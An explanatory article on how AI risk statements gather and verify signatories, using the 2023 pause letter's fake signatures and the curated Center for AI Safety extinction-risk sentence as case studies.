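# Expert signatory lists and open public signing in AI risk statements

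## What a signatory list is and what it can show

People who want to warn the public or a government about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often publish a short text with a list of names beneath it. The practice is much older than AI. Readers rely on the names because they can rarely judge the technical argument themselves. Whoever organises such a statement has to decide who may sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that a selected group of scientists, company heads and other public figures had signed a single sentence about the risk of human extinction. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had invited anyone to sign its letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Its *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810 signatures for that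 letter.

That choice determines how much checking the organisers take on, and it limits what they can truthfully say about the result. A list is also meant for insiders as well as outsiders. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously, meaning that people who share the belief also know that others share it. The organisers of a February 2026 letter for staff at Google and OpenAI reasoned similarly. They wanted both companies to refuse Pentagon demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and they wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

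### Four designs

In a *curated list*, the organisers choose or approve each signer, usually for expertise or prominence. Under *open signing*, anyone may add their name through a public form. The *Terms of participation* of the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, admit anyone aged 16 or over, whatever their profession. *Restricted signing* admits anyone who proves membership of a defined group. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request that the US government help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A *two-tier statement* displays selected prominent signers first and also counts signatures from the public, as the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has done since 2025.

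A curated list can include people who are not experts in its subject. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben. It also includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, although the Center lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as scientists. The Center nonetheless credited the warning to "Top AI Scientists" in the headline of its press release. Anyone using such a list as expert testimony has to separate the two groups and check what each person is an expert in.

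### The decisions behind a list

Two lists of the same design can still differ a good deal because their organisers make smaller decisions that readers rarely see.

Eligibility rules cover organisations as well as people. The Leiden Declaration's organisers bar institutions from the signing form. They may display institutional endorsements separately, but do not count them as signatures.

The pause letter was open to anyone, but its first signers were invited. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with a few AI experts and heads of non-profits, and the other signers learned of it only when someone asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of early signers, describes the first few hundred as experts whom the institute had approached personally. These *launch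 signatories*, the people on the list at publication, matter more than their number suggests because they are the only signers a reporter can name on the first day.

Organisers also choose whose names go on top, so a list can give some signatories more prominence even when the same entry rule applies to everybody. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the *Pacing the Frontier* list on the day it came out and kept the site's order. The list begins with the science chiefs of four companies (Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta), and the anonymous entries start after hundreds of names.

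Organisers also decide whether signers may withhold their names. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, did so. Allowing anonymity brings in people who fear for their jobs, but readers then see only an employer's name and have to trust the organisers that the signature is genuine. Axios reported that the organisers of the letter to Google and OpenAI also verified signatures and let signers stay anonymous.

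A *signature count* is the total that an organiser displays. It may include unverified, anonymous or imported signatures, so it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In July 2026 the site of the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement showed 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, another of the institute's pages had shown 134,015 for the same statement. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not have guessed the other. The gap of some 62,600 is nearly twice the largest earlier list in the institute's index, a letter on autonomous weapons with 34,378 signatures. Different rules about which signatures to include might explain the gap. On the day of the launch, a forum user, plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, had the impression that Ekō's version involved less checking and fed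 into the total.

Finally, organisers choose how much text a signer must accept. The extinction warning has 22 words and contains no policy proposals. The pause letter combined its main demand with six other proposals for governing AI, and within days the Future of Life Institute explained that some signers did not fully agree with it. A longer text gives a government something to act on, but each signer is more likely to disagree with part of it, so a signature is weaker evidence of support for any particular line.

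### Four levels of verification

*Verification* means checking that a signer exists, is the person named, has the stated credentials and agreed to sign. Organisers often use the one word for all four checks, although each rules out a different kind of error.

Control of an email address is the easiest thing to establish about a signer. On the Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* page, a would-be signer requests a link that works once and expires after 20 minutes. Clicking it shows that the signer can read mail sent to that address. This rules out made-up addresses and stops a prankster from using a stranger's real address, but it does not stop anyone from opening a new account in the stranger's name or signing several times from different accounts. Fewer people can get a university address, and the Leiden organisers mark such signatures with a badge. Under the declaration's terms, the badge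 confirms only the email domain, not the affiliation the signer entered.

Confirming a signer's identity requires outside evidence. Moderators of the Leiden Declaration award an identity badge when, for instance, they find a matching university web page or a member of the working group already knows the signer from correspondence. They also accept a matching employment record on ORCID, a service that gives researchers a lasting personal identifier. Such a check rules out impersonation, but it takes staff time, so organisers of large lists tend to ration it. On the Leiden Declaration's public list, some names have an ORCID badge, some have a verified-email badge and some have none. The moderators rely on complaints to catch impersonations that get through. In an ambiguous case, they write to the address behind the signature and remove the name if nobody answers within seven days.

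Confirming who signatories are does not confirm their credentials, because people can give their real names and still overstate their position. Checking a job or degree rules out inflated titles and, where only members of a group may sign, outsiders posing as members. Expert lists and staff letters depend on this check more than on any other, while mass petitions can do without it. The check does not establish that a credential is relevant. For example, a real professorship in geology is little evidence of expertise in machine learning.

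Consent to the text is the level that organisers most easily take for granted, and a list can fail at this level after passing all the others. The Heartland Institute, a US think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, once named more than 500 scientists as co-authors of a report. Most were presumably real people with real posts. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Debunking the debunkers*, the website DeSmogBlog contacted about 150 of them and within days had six dozen outraged replies, one from a geographer who had spent 20 years arguing the opposite. Heartland's president answered that the institute was justified in naming them. An email link or a personal exchange with each scientist would have prevented this, provided the message contained the text. The Leiden Declaration's organisers go further by making signers tick three boxes, keeping a record of the terms in force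 at the time, and promising never to move a signature to a revised declaration automatically.

A person can genuinely consent to sign a statement without agreeing with all of it. *Why They're Worried* concluded that the pause letter's signers, including the experts the institute had approached itself, did not all endorse every line.

The Future of Life Institute checks every published signature using email, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly said they signed. The label is good evidence of identity and consent, but the institute's description mentions no separate check of job titles or degrees. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it had verified signers "through email confirmation or personal contact". Email confirmation is much weaker evidence than personal contact, because it may show only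 that somebody controls a mailbox.

### Worthiness against numbers

The American sociologist Charles Tilly supplied a vocabulary for what organisers gain and lose by being selective. In *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances*, Tilly (1993) traced the modern protest campaign to Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s. Authorities there routinely answered inconvenient demands by saying that the complainers were a handful of malcontents, that most people like them disagreed, and that schemers were manipulating them. Campaigners learned to rebut these charges by showing publicly that they were many, respectable, in agreement and unwilling to give up. In *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, Tilly (2004) abbreviated these qualities as WUNC, for worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The presence of clergy and dignitaries shows worthiness, matching badges show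 unity, signatures on a petition show numbers, and a march through bad weather shows commitment.

Tilly wrote the relation as a product, which he called a kind of scorecard:

numbers × commitment × unity × worthiness

Tilly attached no units to his formula, and nobody could calculate with it, but his argument depends on the four elements being multiplied. One element close to zero pulls the whole product down, whereas if the elements were added, a big enough crowd could outweigh any amount of ridicule. When no element is that weak, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Tilly gave the example of a small movement that displays immense determination.

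Signatory lists face a trade-off between worthiness and numbers. Selection displays worthiness, because organisers can include only names that readers respect, but it keeps the list short. Open signing displays numbers, but any stranger admitted may turn out to be a joke, a duplicate or a crank, and a few of those can damage the standing of everyone else. Tilly observed that powerholders who do not want to grant a demand try to discredit the evidence for each of these elements, which leads to disputes over the size of crowds and whether leaders represent anyone. A two-tier statement is an attempt to display both worthiness and numbers by listing prominent signatories first and the public after them.

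Unity and commitment are harder to show with names alone. A shared text shows some unity, though less if the signers later explain their reservations. Commitment is the harder of the two to show, because signing takes only a minute. Tilly thought that brief public statements suited challengers whose members' commitment and unity were uncertain, which fits many open letters fairly well. Employees who sign by name where their employer can see it do risk something, though presumably less when the chief executive has also signed, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did with "Pacing the Frontier".

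This borrowing calls for caution because Tilly was describing sustained campaigns, which he explicitly distinguished from one-time petitions. He also inferred the scorecard from history. Wouters and Walgrave later tested it experimentally in *Demonstrating Power* by showing altered television reports of a demonstration to Belgian politicians.

### Three claims

What organisers say about a finished list usually comes down to one of three claims, and each calls for different evidence.

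A signatory list can show that people who know the subject are worried if the signatories have relevant credentials and agreed to sign. The number of names hardly matters, since a dozen leading researchers are enough. A curated list cannot show that *most* experts are worried, because nobody knows how many would have declined to sign. Calculating the share who signed requires a *denominator*, the number of people who could have signed. Restricted signing comes closest to providing one, since a company has a finite staff, but even there an employee who did not sign may disagree, may be afraid, or may never have seen the text.

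The claim that "people who usually disagree are worried" is about *breadth* across opposed groups, so it depends on who the signers are. After the launch of the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute asked its newsletter readers who would have predicted that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter. Bannon advised Donald Trump, and Rice served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also described the signers as public figures "across the ideological spectrum". Two names can be enough to support this claim if readers recognise both. Anonymous signers can support it only if their groups are known to be opposed, as when staff of rival companies sign together. However, a few famous signers from opposed camps do not show how common the concern is in either camp.

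Of the three claims, only "many people are worried" needs a large total, so duplicates, false names and unexplained counters weaken it most. Even verified signatures come only from people who chose to sign, and a petition doesn't record those who read the text and disagreed. A hundred thousand genuine signatures show that a hundred thousand people were willing to sign, which is a lot of support for a campaign but a tiny fraction of any large country's population. When the Center for AI Safety described public opinion in 2023, it cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future.

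## Open signing and false names on the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful language model available to the public. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

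According to *Why They're Worried*, the institute sent private invitations weeks before publication, and hundreds of researchers and people in industry accepted. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, advised on the text and signed it. Elon Musk was the best-known signer. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that Musk had no role in the drafting, although Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The institute listed the experts it had invited together with the strangers who filled in the form on its website.

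### How the false names got in

The institute gave journalists the letter under embargo. The letter is dated 22 March, but TIME's story appeared at 12:01 a.m. New York time on Wednesday 29 March, so the embargo probably ended at midnight. Before then, someone shared the letter on social media and false names began to arrive, so the signing form must already have been working.

The journalist Brandon Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates both appeared at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Altman's name caused particular surprise because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work on its next model, though he did not hold that view. When he signed the extinction statement two months later, Fortune (2023) noted that he had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the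 pause".

Gorrell wrote to the institute that night. Anthony Aguirre, its vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their vetting as soon as they found out. Perrigo (2023) also mentioned in the TIME story, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, that Altman's name had appeared and then disappeared, and warned that the magazine could not verify every signature.

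The tighter vetting failed almost at once. After the embargo lifted and the letter spread on Twitter, Altman's name reappeared, and Gorrell then saw the rapper Ja Rule's name at the top of the list. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that impostors had also signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The entry for Xi had his country's name misspelled. LeCun said on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and did not support it.

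The institute stopped adding names to the visible list after it passed 1,100. In a notice above the names, it said it would keep collecting signatures but would not display new ones until its checks had caught up. It also said it had directly verified the people near the top. It gave "high demand" as the reason for holding back new names and did not mention impostors.

The Future of Life Institute gave a fuller explanation on 31 March, in an FAQ about the letter. It blamed the leak on social media and said that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added others to the list before the institute was ready to publish widely. It said that it had since improved its process and that everyone at the top of the list was genuine.

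The leak explains the first Altman entry and the Gates entry well enough. It does not explain the second Altman entry or the Ja Rule entry, because both appeared after the planned release and after a journalist had warned the institute about impostors. The underlying fault seems to have been that the site displayed names before anyone checked them, so every false name was public for long enough that someone could take a screenshot during the launch. Holding each name until a person had read it would have delayed genuine signers by some hours, or by a day or two where staff needed to write to someone. The delay would have done the institute little harm, because reporters already had plenty of invited signers to name.

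### What each check would have caught

The Future of Life Institute now describes several layers of checking, and the impostors of 2023 make a fair test of each.

Email confirmation is the first check. It would have stopped a prankster who signed as Sam Altman with a made-up email address, but not one who created a new email account in Xi Jinping's name.

Spam filters catch bulk and automated entries but do little to stop one person from typing one false name. A duplicate filter might have caught the return of Altman's name, but only if it compared new entries with names that staff had already deleted. The institute does not say whether its filter does this. If an impostor signs first, a duplicate filter can also mistake the real person's signature for the repeat.

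Next, a member of the institute's data vetting team reviews the entry. This would probably have stopped all five impostors if it happened before the names went up. A reviewer needs no special knowledge to doubt that China's president has signed an American think tank's letter. Altman, Gates and LeCun were more plausible, because Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several eminent AI researchers really had signed, but a careful reviewer would have written to them before approving anything. Review works much less well for people who are not famous. A reviewer can't easily tell an invented lecturer from a real one, or notice that a colleague has filled in the form in a real lecturer's name as a joke.

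Either route to the "verified" label, direct contact or a public declaration, would have excluded every known impostor. An email to OpenAI's press office would have shown whether Altman had signed. Public declarations are less work for organisers because prominent signers often announce their support anyway, so staff only have to find the announcement and confirm that the account is real.

In 2023 the institute told Vice that it had verified the notable signers through direct communication, and reporters verified some themselves. Gorrell noted that a Reuters journalist had confirmed the signatures of Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, while Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

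This arrangement puts the most effort into verifying the people whom outsiders could most easily check themselves. It is a sensible use of a small staff, because a false signature in a celebrity's name does more harm than one in a lecturer's. But for most of the 30,000 names, readers rely on an email link, some software and one reviewer's judgement.

### Five impostors among 1,800 names

Reuters put the list at more than 1,800 signatures on Friday 31 March. If it had exactly 1,800, including all five false names, and every other signature was genuine, then 99.7 percent of the list was real. A reporter who telephoned ten signatories picked at random would have had less than a 3 percent chance of finding a false one.

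Readers mostly look for names they know, which are also the names pranksters pick, so they can overestimate how many signatures are false. For example, a reader might recognise 25 of the 1,800 names and learn that five of those, or one in five, are false. At that rate, another 355 of the remaining 1,775 names would be false, but in this example none are.

The reader's one-in-five rate is certainly too high for the rest of the list, since few people would bother to impersonate an obscure lecturer. But if Xi Jinping's name can appear on the list, nobody is reading the names before they go up, and an invented lecturer could appear just as easily and stay there much longer. The reader therefore cannot tell a list with five false names from a list with fifty, because the other forty-five would be people nobody has heard of.

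People who worked in AI reacted similarly. Several told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it". A news report from the launch, techyes' *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, advised readers to treat all new names with caution because people were reportedly adding some as a joke. That advice was sound, but it also reduced the value of every genuine signature that arrived that day. Within the week, The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* treated the impostors as a main part of the story.

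Deleting a false signature does not undo all of the damage. The institute wanted to show how many leading scientists supported a pause, but the false signature gave LeCun, one of the best known, an immediate reason to say publicly that he did not. He might have criticised the letter anyway.

The false names did limited harm. The letter kept collecting signatures, and six months later The Guardian (2023) still reported more than 30,000 signatories. The invited signers probably protected the letter's credibility, because a reporter who distrusted the rest of the list could confirm Musk or Bengio separately and write the story around them.

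### What the genuine signers agreed with

Even when every signature is real, it can be unclear what the signers meant. The pause letter had this problem with the people it cited as well as those who signed it. It cited 12 pieces of research to support its claim that AI could pose profound risks, and Reuters found four experts who objected to this use of their work. One was Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, who complained that the letter took questionable ideas "as a given". Tegmark replied that citing people claims their support only for the sentence in question. That is the usual rule in scholarship, but when a document depends on names for its authority, readers can easily mistake a citation for an endorsement, and checking signatures will not prevent this.

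Several signers also voiced doubts about the letter. Mostaque tweeted that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea and that he did not agree with everything in the letter. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that it wasn't perfect but the spirit was right. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Musk had told a Paris conference, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause". He had wanted to put his opinion on record. Even Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian that he had not expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models.

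*Why They're Worried* is the fullest evidence on how common such reservations were. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote it for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signer with a connection to MIT, because they expected a message from an MIT address to at least reach the inbox. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 percent. They interviewed 21 signatories and offered two online questionnaires to people who had no time to talk. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. All of them read and approved the way the paper presented their views.

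Almost none of these signatories had much hope that a pause would happen when they signed. Several thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Most were also less worried about human extinction than a reader of the letter would assume. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

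They signed anyway to reach developers, governments and the public. Some hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when no company could risk slowing down alone. Others wanted governments to act. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Many wanted public attention, and for that the other names on the list mattered as much as the text. Baeza-Yates signed partly because, "given the main signatories", he expected the letter to have an impact. Launch signatories can therefore attract more signatures as well as reporters, which is one more reason to keep false names away from the top of a list.

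The signatories' worries varied just as much. James Koppel, a software researcher, feared that AI might wipe out humanity and thought even a 1 percent chance of this was reason enough to stop. Vardi preferred to deal with "the clear and present danger" of problems such as political polarisation, more convincing phishing emails and job losses. Others spoke of badly paid content moderators or of a few companies having too much power. All the contributors thought companies were developing AI too fast, and none thought society could leave the technology entirely to the free market.

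The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. Its sample is small and self-selected, and it excludes everyone who declined to sign. MIT is overrepresented because of the extra emails sent there. The main text reports findings as "several", "many" and "almost none", so the study is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one was. It also does not cover the tens of thousands who signed through the public form. They may have agreed with the letter more closely, since nobody had personally asked them for a favour, or they may have read it less carefully.

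However small the sample, it shows that not every expert signer endorsed the text, because one named professor who signed disagreed with almost every line. Full agreement also becomes less likely as the number of demands grows. The pause letter made eight: the pause itself and seven measures for governing AI, although the institute's own answers about the letter mention only six such measures. If a signer had a 90 percent chance of accepting each demand, and the chances were independent, the signer would accept all eight about 43 percent of the time. Real opinions are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but full agreement with a long letter should be the exception.

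Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he weighed up the letter and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". That is a reasonable way to sign, but it limits what readers can infer from a signature. A name under the pause letter is decent evidence that the person thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly, but poor evidence that they expected a catastrophe, thought six months was the right length for a pause, or believed any company would agree to one.

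### Totals that do not match

The number of people who signed is hard to establish. The institute's answers, dated 31 March, counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, but Reuters reported only 1,800 signatures in total that day. The pause in displaying names could explain the difference, because signatures were arriving that the public could not see. The institute also kept updating its answers, so its figures may be from after 31 March.

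Later signature counts differed more widely. Struckman and Kupiec wrote, without giving a source, that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. In September the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000, and Aguirre (2024) gave the same figure in *The Pause Letter* a year after the launch. A copy of the letter's page in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, captured on 23 February 2026, shows 33,705. Later in 2026 the Future of Life Institute displayed 31,810, which was 1,895 fewer, although the form was still open.

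The institute gives no reason beside its counter for the drop, and Struckman and Kupiec do not say how they arrived at 50,000. A total on an open form can fall only if somebody removes signatures or changes the rule for counting them. Removing false entries would be to the institute's credit, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did so. Anyone who quotes a total for the pause letter should at least give its date.

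Organisers' descriptions of the signers can mislead more than the total does. In its September press release, the institute said that "more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders" had signed. It could not have known that, because anyone could use the form and the checks it describes do not include confirming signers' occupations. Six months later, Aguirre was more careful and wrote of more than 30,000 individuals, "including pre-eminent AI experts and industry executives".

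## The selected signatories of the 2023 extinction-risk sentence

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence above a list of signatories its staff had approved. The signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ...". David Krueger, then a computer scientist at Cambridge, had suggested using one sentence because he expected it to win broader agreement than a letter.

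### Private invitations and a public form

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the organisers first shared the text with a few prominent AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI and who had left Google that month to speak more freely about its dangers. The text then reached several leading AI companies, where some employees signed. By publication, more than 350 people had signed. Starting with eminent people makes later recruiting easier, but it also means that the first list drew on the organisers' contacts. A researcher outside those circles may never have seen the text before the launch.

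After that, anyone could apply. The Center for AI Safety placed a form below the names, with a notice that applicants would receive a verification email and that new names might take a little while to appear. Applicants had to confirm a work email address. Staff then decided whether each person was notable enough to include, and looked further into any address they did not trust. The pause letter also had a public form, but its organisers were willing to list anyone who used it, so readers cannot tell from a form alone whether signing is open.

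The Center checked names before displaying them, whereas the Future of Life Institute had displayed them first and checked them afterwards. To appear on the Center's list, a prankster posing as Xi Jinping would have needed a convincing work address and then a staff member's approval. A work address is better evidence of identity than a free webmail account because an employer has issued it. But the Center exaggerates when it tells applicants that an email will "verify your identity".

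Because the Center checked signatures before posting them, few new names appeared in the first days, and some academics complained that people they had persuaded to sign were missing from the page. The list later grew to nearly 700 names, about twice its size at launch and roughly a fiftieth of the pause letter's total. The Center displays no signature count, which makes sense for a list whose authority comes from who is on it. The best-known criticisms of the statement concerned the signers' motives and judgement, not whether signatures such as Hinton's were real.

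### Scientists, executives and a musician

The list includes people from outside AI, though it is often described as experts only, or as AI experts only. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, named a constitutional lawyer, a former president of Estonia and an environmentalist among the signatories. On the same day, Roose called the 350 signatories "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I."

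The Center labels 52 of the first hundred people on the page "AI Scientists" and the other 48 "Other Notable Figures". The 48 include company executives such as Sam Altman and Mira Murati of OpenAI and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. They also include the philosophers David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, a former prime minister of Nepal, two members of the House of Lords and an Apollo 9 astronaut. Further down are the musician Grimes, the actor Ramy Youssef and the head of the conference organiser TED.

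Some of the signatories who are not AI scientists have relevant knowledge. The sentence compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stephen Luby is a professor of infectious diseases, and Allison Macfarlane once chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They can speak with authority about how much attention those dangers deserve, but they have no special insight into whether AI belongs in the same category.

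The labels are rough, so the split is best read as "about half". A director of marketing science at Meta is labelled an AI scientist, but the head of AI research at Google Cloud is not, and two people have no label. Martin Hellman, a pioneer of cryptography, is under "Other Notable Figures". In its press release, the Center for AI Safety listed him with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as one of three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but his award was not for work on AI.

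The lower part of the list includes a professor of art, a clinical haematologist and an assistant professor of exercise science, so staff seem to have treated an academic post in any subject as enough to make someone notable. People probably still describe the list as "expert-only" because nearly everyone on it is an expert in something.

The scientists' credentials are still strong. They include both people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and the two most cited computer scientists in the world. These names are enough to show that serious researchers fear extinction from AI, without the other half of the list.

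### Why 22 words

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies but shared a general concern. He said that a long list of proposed policies "dilutes the message", and told Meyer that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

The arithmetic supports him. The extinction sentence makes roughly two claims, that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk deserves priority similar to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. At the odds used earlier for the pause letter, a signer would accept both claims 81 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for all eight of the letter's demands. With almost any realistic odds, the sentence would still be easier to accept in full than the letter.

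The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, and it gives nobody in particular a duty to act, so the signers have not agreed on any of these. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent over a century and someone who expects extinction within ten years can both sign it. "Global priority" is not quantified either, so a signer need not support any particular budget or law. The page's introduction, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* measured at more than twice the length of the statement, explains why the organisers wanted signatures but adds no commitments.

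One well-known signer, the security expert Schneier, accepted only one of the statement's two claims. Two days after the launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he thought "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

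Schneier's mistake is easier to make than it sounds. The sentence takes the risk of extinction for granted and makes a claim only about its priority, so a quick reader checks the claim and misses the assumption. News editors emphasized the assumption, and Schneier was surprised by headlines such as the BBC's, which had experts warning that AI could lead to extinction. His name was still on the list after it had nearly doubled in length, so at least one signature represents a view that the signer has publicly disowned. A confirmation email could not have prevented this, because he had read the text and agreed to sign.

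Moshe Vardi, who objected to almost every line of the pause letter, also signed the extinction sentence. He may have become more worried in the meantime, or he may have found this text vague enough to accept, but we can't tell which from his signature.

### Who signed one, both or neither

Few people at the leading AI companies signed the pause letter, as Roose noted, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the new statement. Its wording was acceptable both to people who had found the letter too strong and to people who had found it too weak. Altman signed it after complaining that the letter lacked technical nuance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for some two decades, also signed it, though he had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

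Dropping the demand for a pause probably mattered more than brevity. A demand to stop training for six months takes far fewer than 22 words, but it is hard to imagine Altman signing one in 2023. Other things had changed too. A different organisation was asking, and staff had recruited people privately. Hinton no longer worked for Google, and according to Meyer he had held back from criticising any company while he was employed there.

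Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Emad Mostaque signed both the pause letter and the extinction-risk sentence. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, two of the pause letter's most famous signatories, did not sign the sentence. Musk had warned about AI for years, so his absence is poor evidence that he disagreed. Someone missing from a curated list may have refused, overlooked the email or never received an invitation.

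Meta is a clearer case, because the Center's press release pointed out that none of Meta's leaders had signed, and Meyer reported that nobody from the company had. Two Meta employees, a research scientist and the marketing director already mentioned, later joined the list. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, signed neither text.

The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms from existing AI systems, rejected both texts for a different reason. It answered the pause letter in March by arguing that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It circulated the same response in May, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. LeCun thinks the danger of extinction is largely imaginary, while the institute thinks that talk of it protects companies from regulation. These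 objections lead to quite different policies, but a reader of a signatory list can see only that the names are missing.

### What company heads gain

The most common objection to the statement was that the company heads who signed it stood to benefit. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the same institute, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to people shouting "hold me back!" and said they were bluffing, though he also told the magazine that most of them meant well.

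Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the argument more carefully in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They wrote that throughout history the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and that the heads of AI companies are better placed than anyone to do that. The rules those leaders proposed for dangerous future systems would strengthen their position further. Altman, for instance, supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, and a company with a large legal department can comply with a licensing scheme more easily than a newcomer can. Meyer suspected that the statement's vagueness was a large part of its appeal to Altman and to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do.

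This is a good reason to discount the executives' signatures, but a much weaker reason to discount the others. Of the first 50 people on the page, 20 list a post at a company that develops AI, but only seven of the next 50 list a post or a board seat at one. The Center's ordering thus puts the people with the clearest conflict of interest where readers are most likely to look. Of the 52 AI scientists in the first hundred, 35 list no company post. The job titles slightly understate the ties, since Scott Aaronson appears only as a professor in Texas although he was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time. Even so, hopes of favourable regulation cannot explain why so many university professors signed.

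More technology bosses would probably have warned of extinction if such warnings were simply good for business. In June 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia was just as relaxed in a magazine profile that November. Their companies had as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone. Critics who see the warnings as marketing can reply that a young company looking for investors and recruits has more use for a dramatic story than an established one does, so this evidence weakens their case without refuting it.

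Hendrycks replied that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but some of Altman's views are on the public record. In February 2015, he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no product to advertise then, although he would help found OpenAI within months. In November 2023, half a year after signing, he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct. So Altman did not invent the fear for the statement, but his record is poor evidence of how worried he was when he signed.

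Lazar and colleagues also put a dilemma to the signers. If the signers believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they think the danger is some way off and depends on an unforeseeable scientific breakthrough, society should give more weight to harms that are already happening. Schneier agreed with the second point.

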